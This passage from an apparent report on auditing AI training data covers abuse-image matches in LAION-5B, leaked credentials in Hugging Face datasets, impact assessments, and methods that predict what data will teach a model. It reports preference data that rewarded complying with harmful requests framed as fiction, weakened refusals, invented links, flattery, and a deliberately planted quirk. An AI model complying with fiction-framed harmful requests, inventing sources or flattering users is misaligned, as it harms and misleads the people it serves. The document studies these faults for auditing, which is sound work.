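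LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. It had computed a fingerprint for each image in early 2023 for a different purpose, so it could check them all without opening any links. It compared the fingerprints with lists from two child protection organisations and from Thiel.

| Source of the list | Fingerprints | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
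| Internet Watch Foundation | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

The lists overlap, and together they matched 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Thiel had reported as still working. LAION removed them all. It calls 2,236 an upper bound, because many of the other links are probably dead, and argues that claims that the dataset held many thousands of such links are therefore wrong.

However, it is an upper bound only for images on the lists. The two organisations' lists account for at most 1,147 of the links, so at least 1,089 matched only Thiel's much shorter list. Those files must have been altered copies of catalogued images or images that neither organisation had catalogued. Using other methods, Thiel also found many new candidates, which outside experts then verified. Exact matching against the big lists alone would have missed about half of the material now known to be in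 LAION-5B, and nobody knows how much remains.

NudeNet is a dataset of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to build software that detects nudity. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports that it contained nearly 680 images of minors that were known or suspected to be abusive or otherwise harmful. That is about one image in a thousand, compared with one link in 2.6 million for LAION-5B. Part of the difference may come from the method, since the Centre's staff also reviewed images by hand, and part from NudeNet's sources, which included pornography sites. However, the Centre didn't search for abuse images that were new to it.

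### Searching for passwords and personal details

Text needs a different kind of scan, for example to find leaked keys, which programs use to log in to online services. Many keys have a recognisable form, such as a fixed prefix followed by a set number of characters, so software can search for the pattern and then try each key on the service that issued it. Because this test shows whether a key works, false alarms are hardly a problem even in a huge dataset, and leaked keys are about the easiest flaw to confirm in data auditing.

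*Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) describes a scan of every public dataset on Hugging Face, 187 million files in total. The scan found 221,303 different credentials that still worked, spread over 6,003 datasets. Ayrey works for Truffle Security, which sells software for finding leaked credentials and so benefits if the problem sounds large. The team tested the credentials, so the count would be hard to inflate very much, but many of the credentials protect nothing of value. For instance, the scan found thousands of database logins, and the median database on one popular system held only 2.8 megabytes. Names like "test" suggest many of these came from tutorials.

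The others included 223 keys that would let a stranger rewrite their owners' code on GitHub, and 318 that a stranger could use to replace packaged software that people download from Docker Hub. Attackers could use either kind to reach everyone who installs the altered software.

Pattern searches also find personal details with a fixed format, such as credit card numbers. They are much less useful for finding a sentence about somebody's illness or, as the RVL-CDIP audit found, a home address. Sometimes a person has to check the data. During LAION's clean-up, Human Rights Watch sent it 399 links to images that might reveal private information about children. The images were legal, so no fingerprint list would have included them. LAION confirmed private information in only some of the images but removed all the links that matched.

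### What filters remove by mistake

Since fingerprints can't find new material, developers also use classifiers, which estimate how likely an image or a piece of text is to be sexual, hateful or violent. The classifier LAION used when it built LAION-5B gave nearly all of the known abuse images a very high score, but it gave high scores to many other images too. For the re-release, LAION removed everything that scored above 0.95 and had suspicious words in its caption. This removed about 65 million items, or about 29,000 for each known match. Many of them were presumably pornography that few people will miss. LAION still concluded that filters alone aren't reliable enough to keep abuse images out.

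Filtering by web address alone takes less computation than inspecting images. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) found that 1.03% of a sample from CommonPool came from websites that the internet company Cloudflare classes as unsafe for work. If that share holds throughout the collection, its creators could remove about 130 million images without opening any of them, though they would miss explicit pictures on ordinary websites.

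Mistakes by text filters can especially affect minorities. A filter that drops every page with sexual words will also drop health advice for gay teenagers. A filter that looks for slurs may remove a Black writer's account of being called one, while leaving politely worded racism alone. The filtered dataset may contain less abuse but also less writing by the people who receive it.

Peng and colleagues raise a similar concern about photographs. They found five versions of one large face dataset that other researchers had "cleaned" by removing mislabelled or poor images, often in large numbers. If the cleaning software worked less well on some groups, those groups would have lost the largest share of their images. An auditor can check for this by comparing who is in the data before and after filtering, but only if the developers kept what they removed. Developers often discard this data, and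 they can't keep illegal images.

### Copies of withdrawn datasets

One of the keys in Ayrey's scan belonged to a Brazilian lending company. Somebody had pasted it into a chatbot, and the conversation became part of a public dataset that other people copied about 18 times. Deleting the original would have achieved very little, but the company can cancel the key, which makes every copy harmless.

Datasets can stay in use after their creators withdraw them. In 2019 the creators of two face and person recognition datasets, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, withdrew them after criticism of how they had collected the pictures. Peng and colleagues later found MS-Celeb-1M on two file-sharing and archive sites. They also found seven datasets made from one or the other that still contained the original images. In a 20% sample of the papers they studied, researchers used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times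 and DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times in work published in 2020.

Some of those researchers may not have known there was a problem. Microsoft told journalists that it had taken MS-Celeb-1M down "because the research challenge is over", and the dataset's website showed only filler text. The licence, which forbade redistributing the data, disappeared along with the website.

Cleaning up LAION-5B was also difficult because, like CommonPool, it contained only links, and other people held their own copies of the images. Hong and colleagues report that when somebody found their medical records in the dataset, a LAION author replied that the website hosting the images was responsible. LAION couldn't publish a list of the 2,236 links, because people could have used it to find abuse images. Instead, people with old copies of the dataset can compare them with the new version and delete everything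 that is missing from it. The versions differ by tens of millions of items, nearly all of them harmless, so the comparison doesn't reveal which ones are illegal. This works well for people who want to comply, but LAION can't make anyone do it.

Models trained on the data also stay in use. NudeNet was available for download from June 2019 until the Canadian Centre had the identified images removed, and more than 250 academic works cite or use it. Of the 50 the Centre examined, 13 had used the images and 29 had used a classifier trained on them. Removing the images from the download site didn't change that classifier. Image generators may also retain some of the pictures themselves. Hong and colleagues cite research in which Stable Diffusion, when given captions from its training data, produced almost identical copies of the original images.

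## The case for auditing behaviour and effects

People who want auditors to examine behaviour and effects don't usually object to data audits, but they argue that harm also depends on the setting, including who uses a system, what rules they follow and how often they use it. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report from the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), mentions software that analyses asylum seekers' language to help establish their country of origin. Even with the same training data, an asylum seeker may lose nothing if an official corrects the software's mistake, but could lose the right to asylum if officials routinely accept its answers.

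Mökander and colleagues think it is hard to assess any AI system's risks separately from how people use it. Language models make this harder, because one company trains a model and many others adapt it. An auditor who inspected a chatbot's pre-training data could not know that a housing office would use the chatbot to advise tenants. They therefore want separate audits of the company that develops a model, the model before release, and each application built on it.

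How easily an auditor can count a flaw has little to do with how much it harms people. People who favour auditing behaviour and effects can therefore accept that known flaws are easier to check and still hold their view.

### When every record is accurate

Suppose a city has two districts, North and South, each with 1,000 rented buildings, 100 of which have dangerous wiring. Inspectors visit 50 random buildings in each district and record every result correctly. They would expect to find about five cases in each, but by chance they find six in the North and four in the South.

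The city trains a model on these records to predict which district has more dangerous wiring. Each year it makes 70 inspections in that district and 30 in the other, then retrains the model on all the records so far. For the table, we assume that from the second year on, inspectors find dangerous wiring in exactly a tenth of the buildings they visit.

| Year | Visits, North | Visits, South | Cases on record, North | Cases on record, South |
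|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no model) | 50 | 50 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 70 | 30 | 13 | 7 |
| 3 | 70 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 70 | 30 | 27 | 13 |
| 5 | 70 | 30 | 34 | 16 |

The North now looks twice as dangerous as the South, although the two are equally dangerous. Under the model, inspectors found 12 cases in the South, where an even split of visits would have found 20. Tenants in about eight buildings there are still living with wiring that could start a fire. The extra cases found in the North offset those missed in the South, so a city that tracked only the total would not notice the problem.

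This is a feedback loop, in which the predictions determine where the city collects its next data, and the new data then seem to confirm the predictions. An audit of the first year's records would have found no wrong results, no duplicates and equal coverage of the districts. The original gap was not a warning sign either, because with samples this small, one district would lead by chance about 87% of the time.

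Someone who later divided cases by visits would get roughly 10% for both districts, but they would have to know how the city uses the predictions, which isn't in the first year's records. The city could break the loop by choosing some buildings at random each year. A hiring model can create a similar loop, because an employer learns how well people do a job only if it hires them.

Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, raise a related worry about the 409 AI systems in the Canadian government's public register. Many of the systems rely on case files, inspection reports and other administrative records, which they call "frozen bureaucratic interpretations". A model trained on such records may predict that old patterns will recur and miss whatever the officials who wrote them missed. Das, Tessono and colleagues studied the register's descriptions and didn't test the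 systems, so they can't say how often this happens.

### How an impact assessment proceeds

An impact assessment starts from the planned use of a system. Suppose a city council wants software to screen applicants for jobs as care workers. The assessment team first describes the decision, including what happens to applicants with low scores and who can overrule the software. It then lists everyone the software could affect. These include applicants, people who might now decide not to apply, the managers who will see the scores, and the older people who need care.

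Next, the team asks some of these people what could go wrong, without limiting them to a prepared list. It judges how likely and serious each possible harm is, and makes someone responsible for remedying it. Its notes might include these three entries.

| Possible harm | Who raised it | Likelihood | Severity | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good carers don't apply because software will screen them | Job centre adviser | Medium | High | Offer a human interview and watch application numbers |
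| The software gives low scores to people with strong accents | Applicants | Unknown | High | Test it on recordings of varied speakers before launch |
| Managers stop reading applications properly | Union representative | High | Medium | Have managers explain a sample of rejections |

A data audit might help with the accent problem if it found few accented speakers in the training recordings, but it would be unlikely to reveal the other two harms.

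After the launch, the team monitors applications, errors and complaints and revises its list. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) recommends also tracking staff workload and updating the assessment whenever the model, its supplier or the setting changes. It adds that regulators, worker representatives and affected communities need enough information to check whether the safeguards work in practice.

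### Canada's questionnaire and the EU's assessment

Canadian federal departments must complete an impact assessment for software that makes or supports administrative decisions. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, each worth a set number of points.

| Subject | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
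| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

Data are worth slightly more points than impact, so even this assessment is partly a review of data. A system's share of the points determines its level, from "little to no impact" (up to 25%) to "very high impact" (above 75%). Higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as more human involvement in decisions.

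Another 41 questions cover safeguards and are worth up to 77 points. A department that earns at least 80% of those points can deduct 15% from its risk score. For example, a project with 90 risk points scores 53% and counts as high impact. With the deduction, its score falls to 76.5 points, or 45%, which counts as moderate impact. Consultation is worth just 10 of the 77 points, so a department that earned none of them could still reach 87% and qualify for the deduction.

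The scoring instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, but on questions about risk, a department that never looked into a harm can get the same score as one that investigated and ruled it out.

Departments complete the questionnaire when they begin designing a system and again before launch, then publish the result and review it on a schedule. The rules now also cover internal services such as hiring, according to the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

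The EU version is more open-ended and has no score. Under Article 27 of the EU AI Act, an organisation that plans to use certain high-risk systems must describe how it will use them, how often and for how long. It must identify the groups likely to be affected and the specific harms they could suffer. It must also explain how people will oversee the system and how the organisation will respond if a harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints. The organisation then sends the results to a regulator and updates them if something changes.

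This duty, which doesn't apply yet, covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. Our city council would have to assess its hiring software, but an ordinary private employer would not. Article 27 doesn't require the council to ask applicants what they think could go wrong.

Organisations already have experience with narrower assessments, such as those of data protection or environmental effects. *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that these cover one right or a group of related rights, whereas the Act's new fundamental rights assessment presumably has to consider every fundamental right that a system might affect. This breadth makes an assessor more likely to notice something unexpected, but it also makes it harder to know when the assessment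 is complete.

### Testing a system without a full assessment

A behavioural audit is narrower, because the auditor chooses an outcome beforehand, such as the share of women a hiring model selects. Other auditors can repeat the test and compare results. But the chosen outcome may capture only part of the harm. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute discusses a company that requires its face recognition accuracy to differ by no more than 10% between young Black women and older white men. An auditor who checks that target learns little about how it feels when a machine repeatedly fails to recognise someone, or about any money that person loses as a result.

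In exploratory testing, experts or ordinary users try out a system and report whatever looks harmful, rather than checking for a fixed outcome. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (Cha, 2026) cites research in which users found that image generators gave stereotyped pictures of non-Western cultures and neglected disabled people. Professional testers can easily miss such problems if they don't belong to the affected communities.

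Exploration can show that a problem exists, but it can't reliably show how common the problem is, because testers deliberately look for problems. It also examines only what a system produces, so typing questions into the council's software would not reveal that the council's managers have stopped reading applications.

### Harms that build up over long use

Cha's main argument, published in August 2026, is that even good behavioural tests can miss harms from AI systems that adapt to each user. Many tests begin with an empty memory, but a personalised chatbot draws on earlier conversations. Two people who ask it the same question may get different answers, so an auditor has no single fixed behaviour to test.

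Suppose a woman uses a chatbot to look for work. In March she rejects two jobs with long commutes because her son is ill, and the chatbot remembers. Her son recovers, but the chatbot keeps listing jobs close to home. After a year she has read forty lists, none of which included the better-paid jobs in the next city. Every list was accurate and reflected something she had said. An auditor who tested a new account would see the better-paid jobs, and one who read a single list of hers would find nothing wrong, so both would miss the problem.

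Cha also criticises audits that define harm by broad groups, since two people of the same race or sex can reasonably disagree about whether an answer is offensive. One person's view can change as well. Somebody may enjoy getting recipes from their own culture, then come to feel that the chatbot sees them as a stereotype. (Cha sets aside slurs and open abuse, which nearly everyone agrees are harmful.)

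Cha argues that letting a chatbot learn what each person dislikes would be unfair to people whose views differ from its defaults, because they would have to correct it more often and reveal more about themselves in doing so. Cha would rather let users mark a harmful answer during the conversation and explain it if they wish. Users could also read other people's descriptions of similar problems and accept or reject them. Their choices would shape later answers directly, so they wouldn't have to wait for a developer to act on a report.

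The basic point is right, because a test without memory can't detect an effect of memory. But Cha's position paper doesn't test its proposal, so it doesn't show how common these harms are. It also focuses on harms that users can recognise and report. The woman looking for work may never learn which jobs she missed, so she would have no reason to mark any of the lists. An auditor might do better by creating two artificial accounts, each with a year of history that is identical except for the rejected jobs, and comparing their results. That wouldn't capture how a real person feels about the answers, which is what Cha most wants to know.

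Cha acknowledges that people may not trust a large company with such reports and that companies could ignore them. Disagreement among users would also make the results hard to measure.

### What completed assessments found and missed

In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared a completed Canadian impact assessment with what applicants wrote online. The assessment covers software that Canada's immigration department uses to sort visitor visa applications by complexity and to find some applicants eligible automatically. Officers make every refusal, and the department says they don't see the software's analysis. The department rated the system's overall impact as moderate and its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". Only nine of the assessment's 65 risk questions invited a long written answer.

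Das, Ahmed and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about Canadian immigration. About 5% of the posts fell into groups specifically about visitor visas. Applicants were mostly trying to work out why officers had refused them and how long they would wait. One was pregnant and wanted her parents with her for the birth, but the department had already refused them once. The researchers conclude that the assessment didn't adequately capture how waiting and uncertainty affect people's work and families.

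This is a fair criticism of the questionnaire but weak evidence about the software. Applicants couldn't tell whether the software had affected their case, officers had made the refusals, and people who post on Reddit may have had unusually bad experiences. The department had consulted academics, the privacy commissioner and immigration lawyers, but a survey of applicants would have been a more direct way to learn about waiting. An assessor should also ask whether the software's own approvals become training examples. A government peer review endorsed retraining the models every three months, and training on those approvals could gradually reinforce the software's earlier judgements.

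*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) criticised an earlier Canadian assessment of a tool that reads employee reviews. Officials had answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stakes were very high, with no room to elaborate. The assessment barely discussed why the tool might cause harm and gave only the general type of its training data. In June 2025 the Canadian government added more detailed questions about systems and their impacts, according to its *Progress on AI in government*.

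Discussion seems to work better than a questionnaire alone. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) reports on 15 pilots in the Netherlands, mostly at government bodies, of an assessment in which staff from different fields discuss an algorithm together. Sceptical participants came to think better of the assessment. One organisation said the process had revealed problems that needed action, even outside the project. In some pilots, the group found no threat to fundamental rights but did find an ethical problem that a fixed list of rights would probably have missed, and that was serious enough to take back to the people responsible.

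These results are a little less reliable because the organisations had volunteered and Utrecht University helped run pilots of an assessment it had developed. The feedback also came from the participants, so it is better evidence of how useful they found the sessions than of any benefit to the public.

Few organisations were doing anything similar voluntarily. FRA's researchers conducted 38 interviews in five countries with developers, users and experts about AI in asylum, education, employment, policing and public benefits, according to Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact*. None of the developers or users of potentially high-risk systems assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly looked at data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks. The interviews ended in early 2025, before anyone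 was required to do more.

### Objections to open-ended assessment

Critics say open-ended assessments have no clear stopping point. Participants in the Dutch pilots often couldn't tell when they had answered a question well enough, and the document gave no guidance on this. The standard five-hour format was plenty for many cases but too short for others. Groups sometimes had time to discuss data quality only in the abstract, when they needed to investigate it.

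Defenders of auditing behaviour and effects can reply that a team never has to finish searching for unknown harms. It can set a date for deciding whether to launch, act on what it knows by then, and keep monitoring. Canada's scheduled reviews work this way, and Canada acknowledges in its guidance that developers can't fully anticipate the risks. This solves the practical problem, but an assessor still can't put an upper limit on the undiscovered harm, as they could for a known flaw by checking a random sample.

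The results also depend on who takes part. Sessions in the Dutch pilots had between three and twenty participants. Large groups included people who knew little about the case and slowed everyone down, while groups limited to essential staff sometimes had nobody to ask critical questions. Some organisations doubted that a citizens' panel would add anything. In FRA's interviews, people who worked with the same system sometimes disagreed about whether it was high-risk.

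One reply is that different people notice different harms, so variation is a reason to ask more people. Canadian officials quoted in the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* say that assessments improved when departments involved lawyers and subject specialists as well as IT staff. That is plausible, but an organisation that wants a clean result can still choose people who are unlikely to raise problems. Assessors should disclose whom they asked, and list the harms that only one person raised alongside those that everyone mentioned.

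Another objection is that interviews can't show how common a harm is. If six of 20 interviewees say that a long wait made them miss a family event, nobody can conclude that 30% of applicants did, because the assessor didn't choose the interviewees at random. But open-ended interviews are better than sampling at finding harms, and once they have identified one, an auditor can survey a random sample to estimate how common it is. If 30% of a random sample of 400 applicants report missing a family event because of a long wait, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points.

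Weak independence is harder to fix. In both Canada and the EU, the organisation that wants to use a system assesses it. Canada requires an outside review for systems with more than a little impact, but the review of the visa software covered the modelling in much more depth than how officers make decisions.

Communities can run assessments themselves. Young and Kneese (2025), in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, describe a community assessment of a computer vision pilot in San José. The pilot became front-page news while the assessment was under way. They ask who should pay for such work and how organisations respond to the evidence. Outsiders are less likely to protect a project, but they usually can't stop it.

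An assessment can become a formality. Straatman and colleagues warn against treating theirs as a "checkbox", and say that a favourable result doesn't mean an organisation should go ahead. Das, Tessono and colleagues have a similar concern about Canada's register, whose entries seldom explain how staff learn to recognise a system's mistakes. Making someone publicly accountable for each remedy would help, as would letting that person suspend the system. Data audits can become a formality too, as the perfect coverage score in ETSI's census trial showed.

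## The case for predicting what data will teach a model

Suppose a city council builds a chatbot for tenants and pays people to choose the better of two answers to each question. The reviewers tend to prefer answers that link to an official-looking page, and they rarely click the links. An auditor who checks these pairs for label errors will find none, because every label correctly records which answer the reviewer preferred. An impact assessment could easily miss the problem too, since nobody has seen the chatbot invent a link yet. But a model trained on thousands of these pairs may learn to include links whether or not the pages exist.

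People who hold the third view think an auditor could find this problem before training. Reading pairs one at a time won't reveal it, because no single pair contains it. The auditor would instead run the whole dataset through a model and measure what the examples have in common. If this works, developers can change the data before training a faulty model, and they may learn about faults nobody had listed.

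Researchers have recently published several ways to do this. They differ a lot in how much the auditor has to suspect beforehand.

### Persona vectors

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A trait such as flattery often corresponds to a direction in these numbers, so more flattering text produces activations further along it. Runjin Chen, Jack Lindsey and others named these directions persona vectors in 2025.

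To find a direction for flattery, an auditor collects flattering and neutral answers, averages the activations for each group, and subtracts the neutral average from the flattering one. Real models use thousands of numbers per layer, but this example uses two. If flattering answers average (5, 6) and neutral ones average (2, 2), the difference is (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives the direction v = (0.6, 0.8).

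The auditor then compares each answer in the dataset with the one the model would have given to the same question:

shift = average of (activations for the dataset's answer − activations for the model's own answer) · v

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. If a dataset answer differs from the model's own by (1, 3), its shift is 0.6 + 2.4 = 3.0, so training on it should make the model more flattering. An answer that differs by (4, −3) is very unlike what the model would have written, but its shift is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so it isn't more flattering.

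*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) applies similar arithmetic to the answers of trained models and divides the result by the spread of the original model's answers, which makes shifts easier to compare. It uses directions for seven traits: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, optimistic, impolite, apathetic and humorous. According to the paper, these names only label a measurement, so a shift along "evil" is not a psychological diagnosis.

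Directions found before training may still be meaningful afterwards. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that these directions form early in pre-training and can still be used to change the model's behaviour after post-training.

This method only tests for traits that somebody has chosen. A dataset's average can also hide a small group of bad examples. If 260 of 260,000 answers have a shift of 3 toward flattery and the rest have none, the average is 0.003. An auditor could find the 260 by sorting the examples by their individual shifts, but only after deciding to look for flattery.

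### Injecting a dataset's average

In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose a method that doesn't need examples of the trait. It simulates training by adding a summary of the data to a model that has never trained on it.

1. Run each training example through the model and record the activations at the last token, for every layer.
2. Average them over the n examples, so that h = (1/n) × Σ hᵢ.
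3. Ask the model a test question, and add α × h to its activations as it answers. The number α sets the strength of the push.
4. Count how often the answers show the behaviour in question, and compare this with the model's usual rate.

Averaging helps because it cancels much of what differs between examples. A number that is 9, −8, 6 and −7 across four examples averages zero. One that is 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 averages 0.5, even though it was barely noticeable in any one example.

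Wang and colleagues tested this on datasets that make a model favour something they never mention, such as pandas. People and AI models had screened the examples for any visible connection. The researchers then asked questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" These are the results for Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model.

| Favourite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
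| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The predictions for pandas and the UK are very close. The prediction for Reagan has the right direction, but its size is far off. The prediction for New York is wrong. However, training on ordinary data also cut the preference for New York, to 0.8%, so the biased data may have moved it slightly in the predicted direction while something else moved it much further the other way.

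The method can also predict changes in safety. Before training, the same model gave unsafe answers to about 41% of a set of hostile prompts. Training on harmless instructions that never mentioned safety raised this to 45%, while the method predicted 52%. The method also correctly predicted that unsafe answers would rise after training on ordinary, secure computer code, which few auditors would have worried about.

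Choosing α is a serious difficulty. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. In one test on the Reagan data, which used only four examples, the predicted rate was 15.6% with α at 1 and 17.6% at 2, but it fell to zero at 3 because a large α makes the model write nonsense. An auditor who doesn't yet know how the trained model will behave can't easily tell which value to trust.

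*From Data to Behavior* (ICLR 2026) reports in its abstract that prediction takes about 20% of the computation that training does. For the panda data, prediction took about 7 minutes and training took 42. When training is this short, a developer might as well train the model and ask it about pandas. The saving would matter more for large models, but the method has not been tested on the largest ones. The test datasets also contained only biased examples, and Wang and colleagues expect prediction to be harder when biased and normal data are mixed.

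The method doesn't require a list of suspicious words, but the auditor still has to ask the right question. For example, they have to ask about animals to learn about pandas.

### Comparing preferred and rejected answers

Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, has a method that doesn't require a question about the data to start with. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler et al., 2026) describes how it works on preference data. Developers often train on such data with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. The model will probably learn to produce more of whatever is more common in the preferred answers.

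To measure this, the method uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that translates a model's activations into about 65,000 "features". Only around 128 are active at a time, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as scripture or an apology.

1. Record how often each feature is active in the preferred and rejected answers.
2. Group features that tend to be active together. This produced 814 groups, which serve as the concepts.
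3. Sort the pairs into 512 topics according to the concepts in both answers, ignoring which answer won.
4. Score each feature in each pair. It gets +1 if it is active on more than 1% of the tokens in the preferred answer only, −1 if this is true of the rejected answer only, and 0 otherwise. Average these scores over the features in a concept.
5. For each topic and concept, subtract the average score outside the topic from the average score inside it.

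Suppose a topic contains four pairs about weapons in fiction, and their scores for the concept "refusal" are −0.6, −0.4, −0.5 and +0.1. The average is −0.35. If refusal averages +0.05 in the rest of the dataset, subtracting that gives −0.40, which suggests that training will make the model less willing to refuse such requests. The subtraction matters because preferred answers may simply be longer, which gives every feature more chances to be active.

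The method groups pairs by topic without considering which answer won. If it had grouped them by their winners and then tested whether the winners differed, it would have found a difference automatically.

A second version starts by grouping prompts that have something in common, such as being about physics, and measures how the preferred answers in each group differ from the rejected ones. This is better suited to finding a habit that appears only in unusual circumstances. In both versions, software suggests a plain-language label for each group, and people browse the strongest results without having to name a behaviour before the search.

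### What the R² of 0.9 measures

Bhalla and colleagues tested the method on Dolci, a public dataset of roughly 260,000 preference pairs. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) made it to train its open Olmo 3 models. The researchers mostly used a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, and trained it on Dolci's example answers before training it on the preference pairs.

For each concept, they used the difference between preferred and rejected answers in Dolci to predict how DPO would change the model's answers. They then gave the model prompts from Dolci before and after DPO, and measured how much more or less often each concept appeared in its answers. The predicted and actual changes had an R² of 0.9, so the predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation between concepts.

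That is a strong result, but it doesn't mean that the method finds 90% of harmful behaviours. The same kind of features measured both the prediction and the outcome, and the prompts came from the training data, so the figure doesn't show how well the method predicts behaviour in unfamiliar situations. This version is also best at finding broad habits such as formatting, tone and standard refusals.

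The version that starts from prompts had an R² of only 0.58. Bhalla and colleagues think this is because its groups often make up only around 0.1% of the data, so training on them has less effect. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, an article for the public, gives only the 0.9 figure, even though the prompt-based version found most of the odd behaviours it describes. The company is building the technique into Silico, a platform for people who train models, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise the higher number.

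### What the method found in Dolci

The main version predicted that Dolci would weaken refusals. In some preference pairs, the prompt presents a harmful request as fiction, and the preferred answer complies while the rejected one refuses. One prompt asks a rogue AI called "Data" to find a dealer in a fictional world without ethics. After DPO, the model was more likely to comply with harmful requests, as predicted. When asked to describe an illegal gun modification for a thriller, the model refused before DPO but tried to help afterward.

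Part of the change was welcome, because after DPO the model also refused fewer harmless questions, including ones that only sound dangerous. An auditor who saw only that refusals had become less common couldn't tell whether the drop was a fault.

The other version revealed narrower problems. After DPO, the model added many more links to its answers when prompts asked for resources on sensitive subjects. The researchers checked the links and found that nearly all were invented, so the model had learned what a helpful answer looks like without learning to find real pages.

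Another group contained pseudo-profound or nonsensical questions about physics. The earlier model answered these neutrally, while the later one praised the person asking. Goodfire had expected DPO to increase flattery generally, but standard tests showed almost no change, so anyone relying on them would have concluded there was no problem.

The strangest group was fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills the fish. The preferred answers described the scene vividly, and the rejected ones politely declined. After DPO, the model became keen to write these stories. They are hardly the worst thing a chatbot could produce, but it is difficult to imagine anyone including them on an audit checklist. (The method also found examples that help a model recognise which benchmark a question came from, which is a more ordinary problem for anyone testing it.)

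Ai2 (2026) describes both the weakened refusals and the fan fiction. It notes that researchers already knew to test for harmful compliance, but nobody had defined the fan fiction as something to monitor. Ai2's article relies on Goodfire's experiments, so it isn't an independent replication. But Ai2 made the dataset, so it has little reason to exaggerate the dataset's faults, though it has an interest in showing that open data are useful.

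Bhalla and colleagues also planted a quirk of their own, a reference to a real incident involving goblins at OpenAI. They rewrote the example answers for 5% of prompts to include goblins and added preference pairs that favored the answer with goblins. The resulting model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated test questions.

Goodfire says its method could both identify the quirk and remove it, but the experiment is better evidence of removal than of identification. The researchers knew what they had planted, and they used separate examples of goblin-filled answers to find the matching direction in the model. This is different from giving the dataset to someone who has never heard about the goblins and asking what is wrong with it.

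### Which faults the repairs removed

After finding a fault, developers can delete the responsible examples or parts of them. They can also keep the data and change the reward, which Bhalla and colleagues call reward shaping:

new reward = old reward − λ × concept score

Suppose an answer with an invented link has a reward of 2.0 and a link score of 1.5, while a plain answer has a reward of 1.0 and a link score of zero. With λ at 0.5, the first answer's reward falls to 1.25, so its advantage shrinks from 1.0 to 0.25 and training pushes the model much less toward adding links. The researchers also tried pushing the model's activations along the concept's direction during training, and adding instructions to produce the unwanted behaviour so that the model would associate the behaviour with those instructions.

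The table shows how well the best repair worked for each fault.

| Fault | Result of the best repair |
|---|---|
| Weakened refusals | Mostly successful, with reward shaping the most consistent across four models |
| Invented links | Partly reduced, and the reduction was statistically significant |
| Flattery about physics | Lower on average, but not significantly |
| Fish fan fiction | Lower on average, but not significantly |
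| Recognising benchmarks | Lower on average, but not significantly |
| Planted goblins | Substantially reduced |

The repairs therefore worked best on a broad behaviour and an artificial one. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the narrow faults are hard to separate from other things the model is learning. Formatting posed a similar problem, since discouraging bold text could also reduce tables and emojis.

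The model kept writing the fan fiction even after the researchers searched for the relevant phrases and deleted those preference pairs. They then found a much larger group of similar stories in the example answers from the previous stage of training. The model may already have learned the habit there, and other preference pairs could have strengthened it. An auditor who examines only one stage's data can remove a real cause without stopping the behaviour.

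### Forecasting from the text alone

All of these methods require access to a model's activations, which companies rarely give to outsiders. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) describes a method that needs only the data and the ability to ask the model questions. It predicts whether training on that data will increase a named failure, such as flattery or deception.

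The method combines four signals:

- how often this failure increased in earlier training runs on other models and datasets
- how consistently the data push towards this failure, according to an AI that samples 100 to 200 of the 1,000 examples and writes a report
- the strongest push towards any of the failures under study
- how often the model already shows the failure before training.

A logistic regression then turns the signals, s₁ to s₄, into a probability:

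p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄))

The weights, w₀ to w₄, come from past training runs whose outcomes are known.

Chen and colleagues built a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions from 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure. They fitted the forecaster to the weaker models, then tested it on the five most capable ones and on datasets it had not seen. This design is sensible because a developer will usually want a forecast for a model stronger than those already tested.

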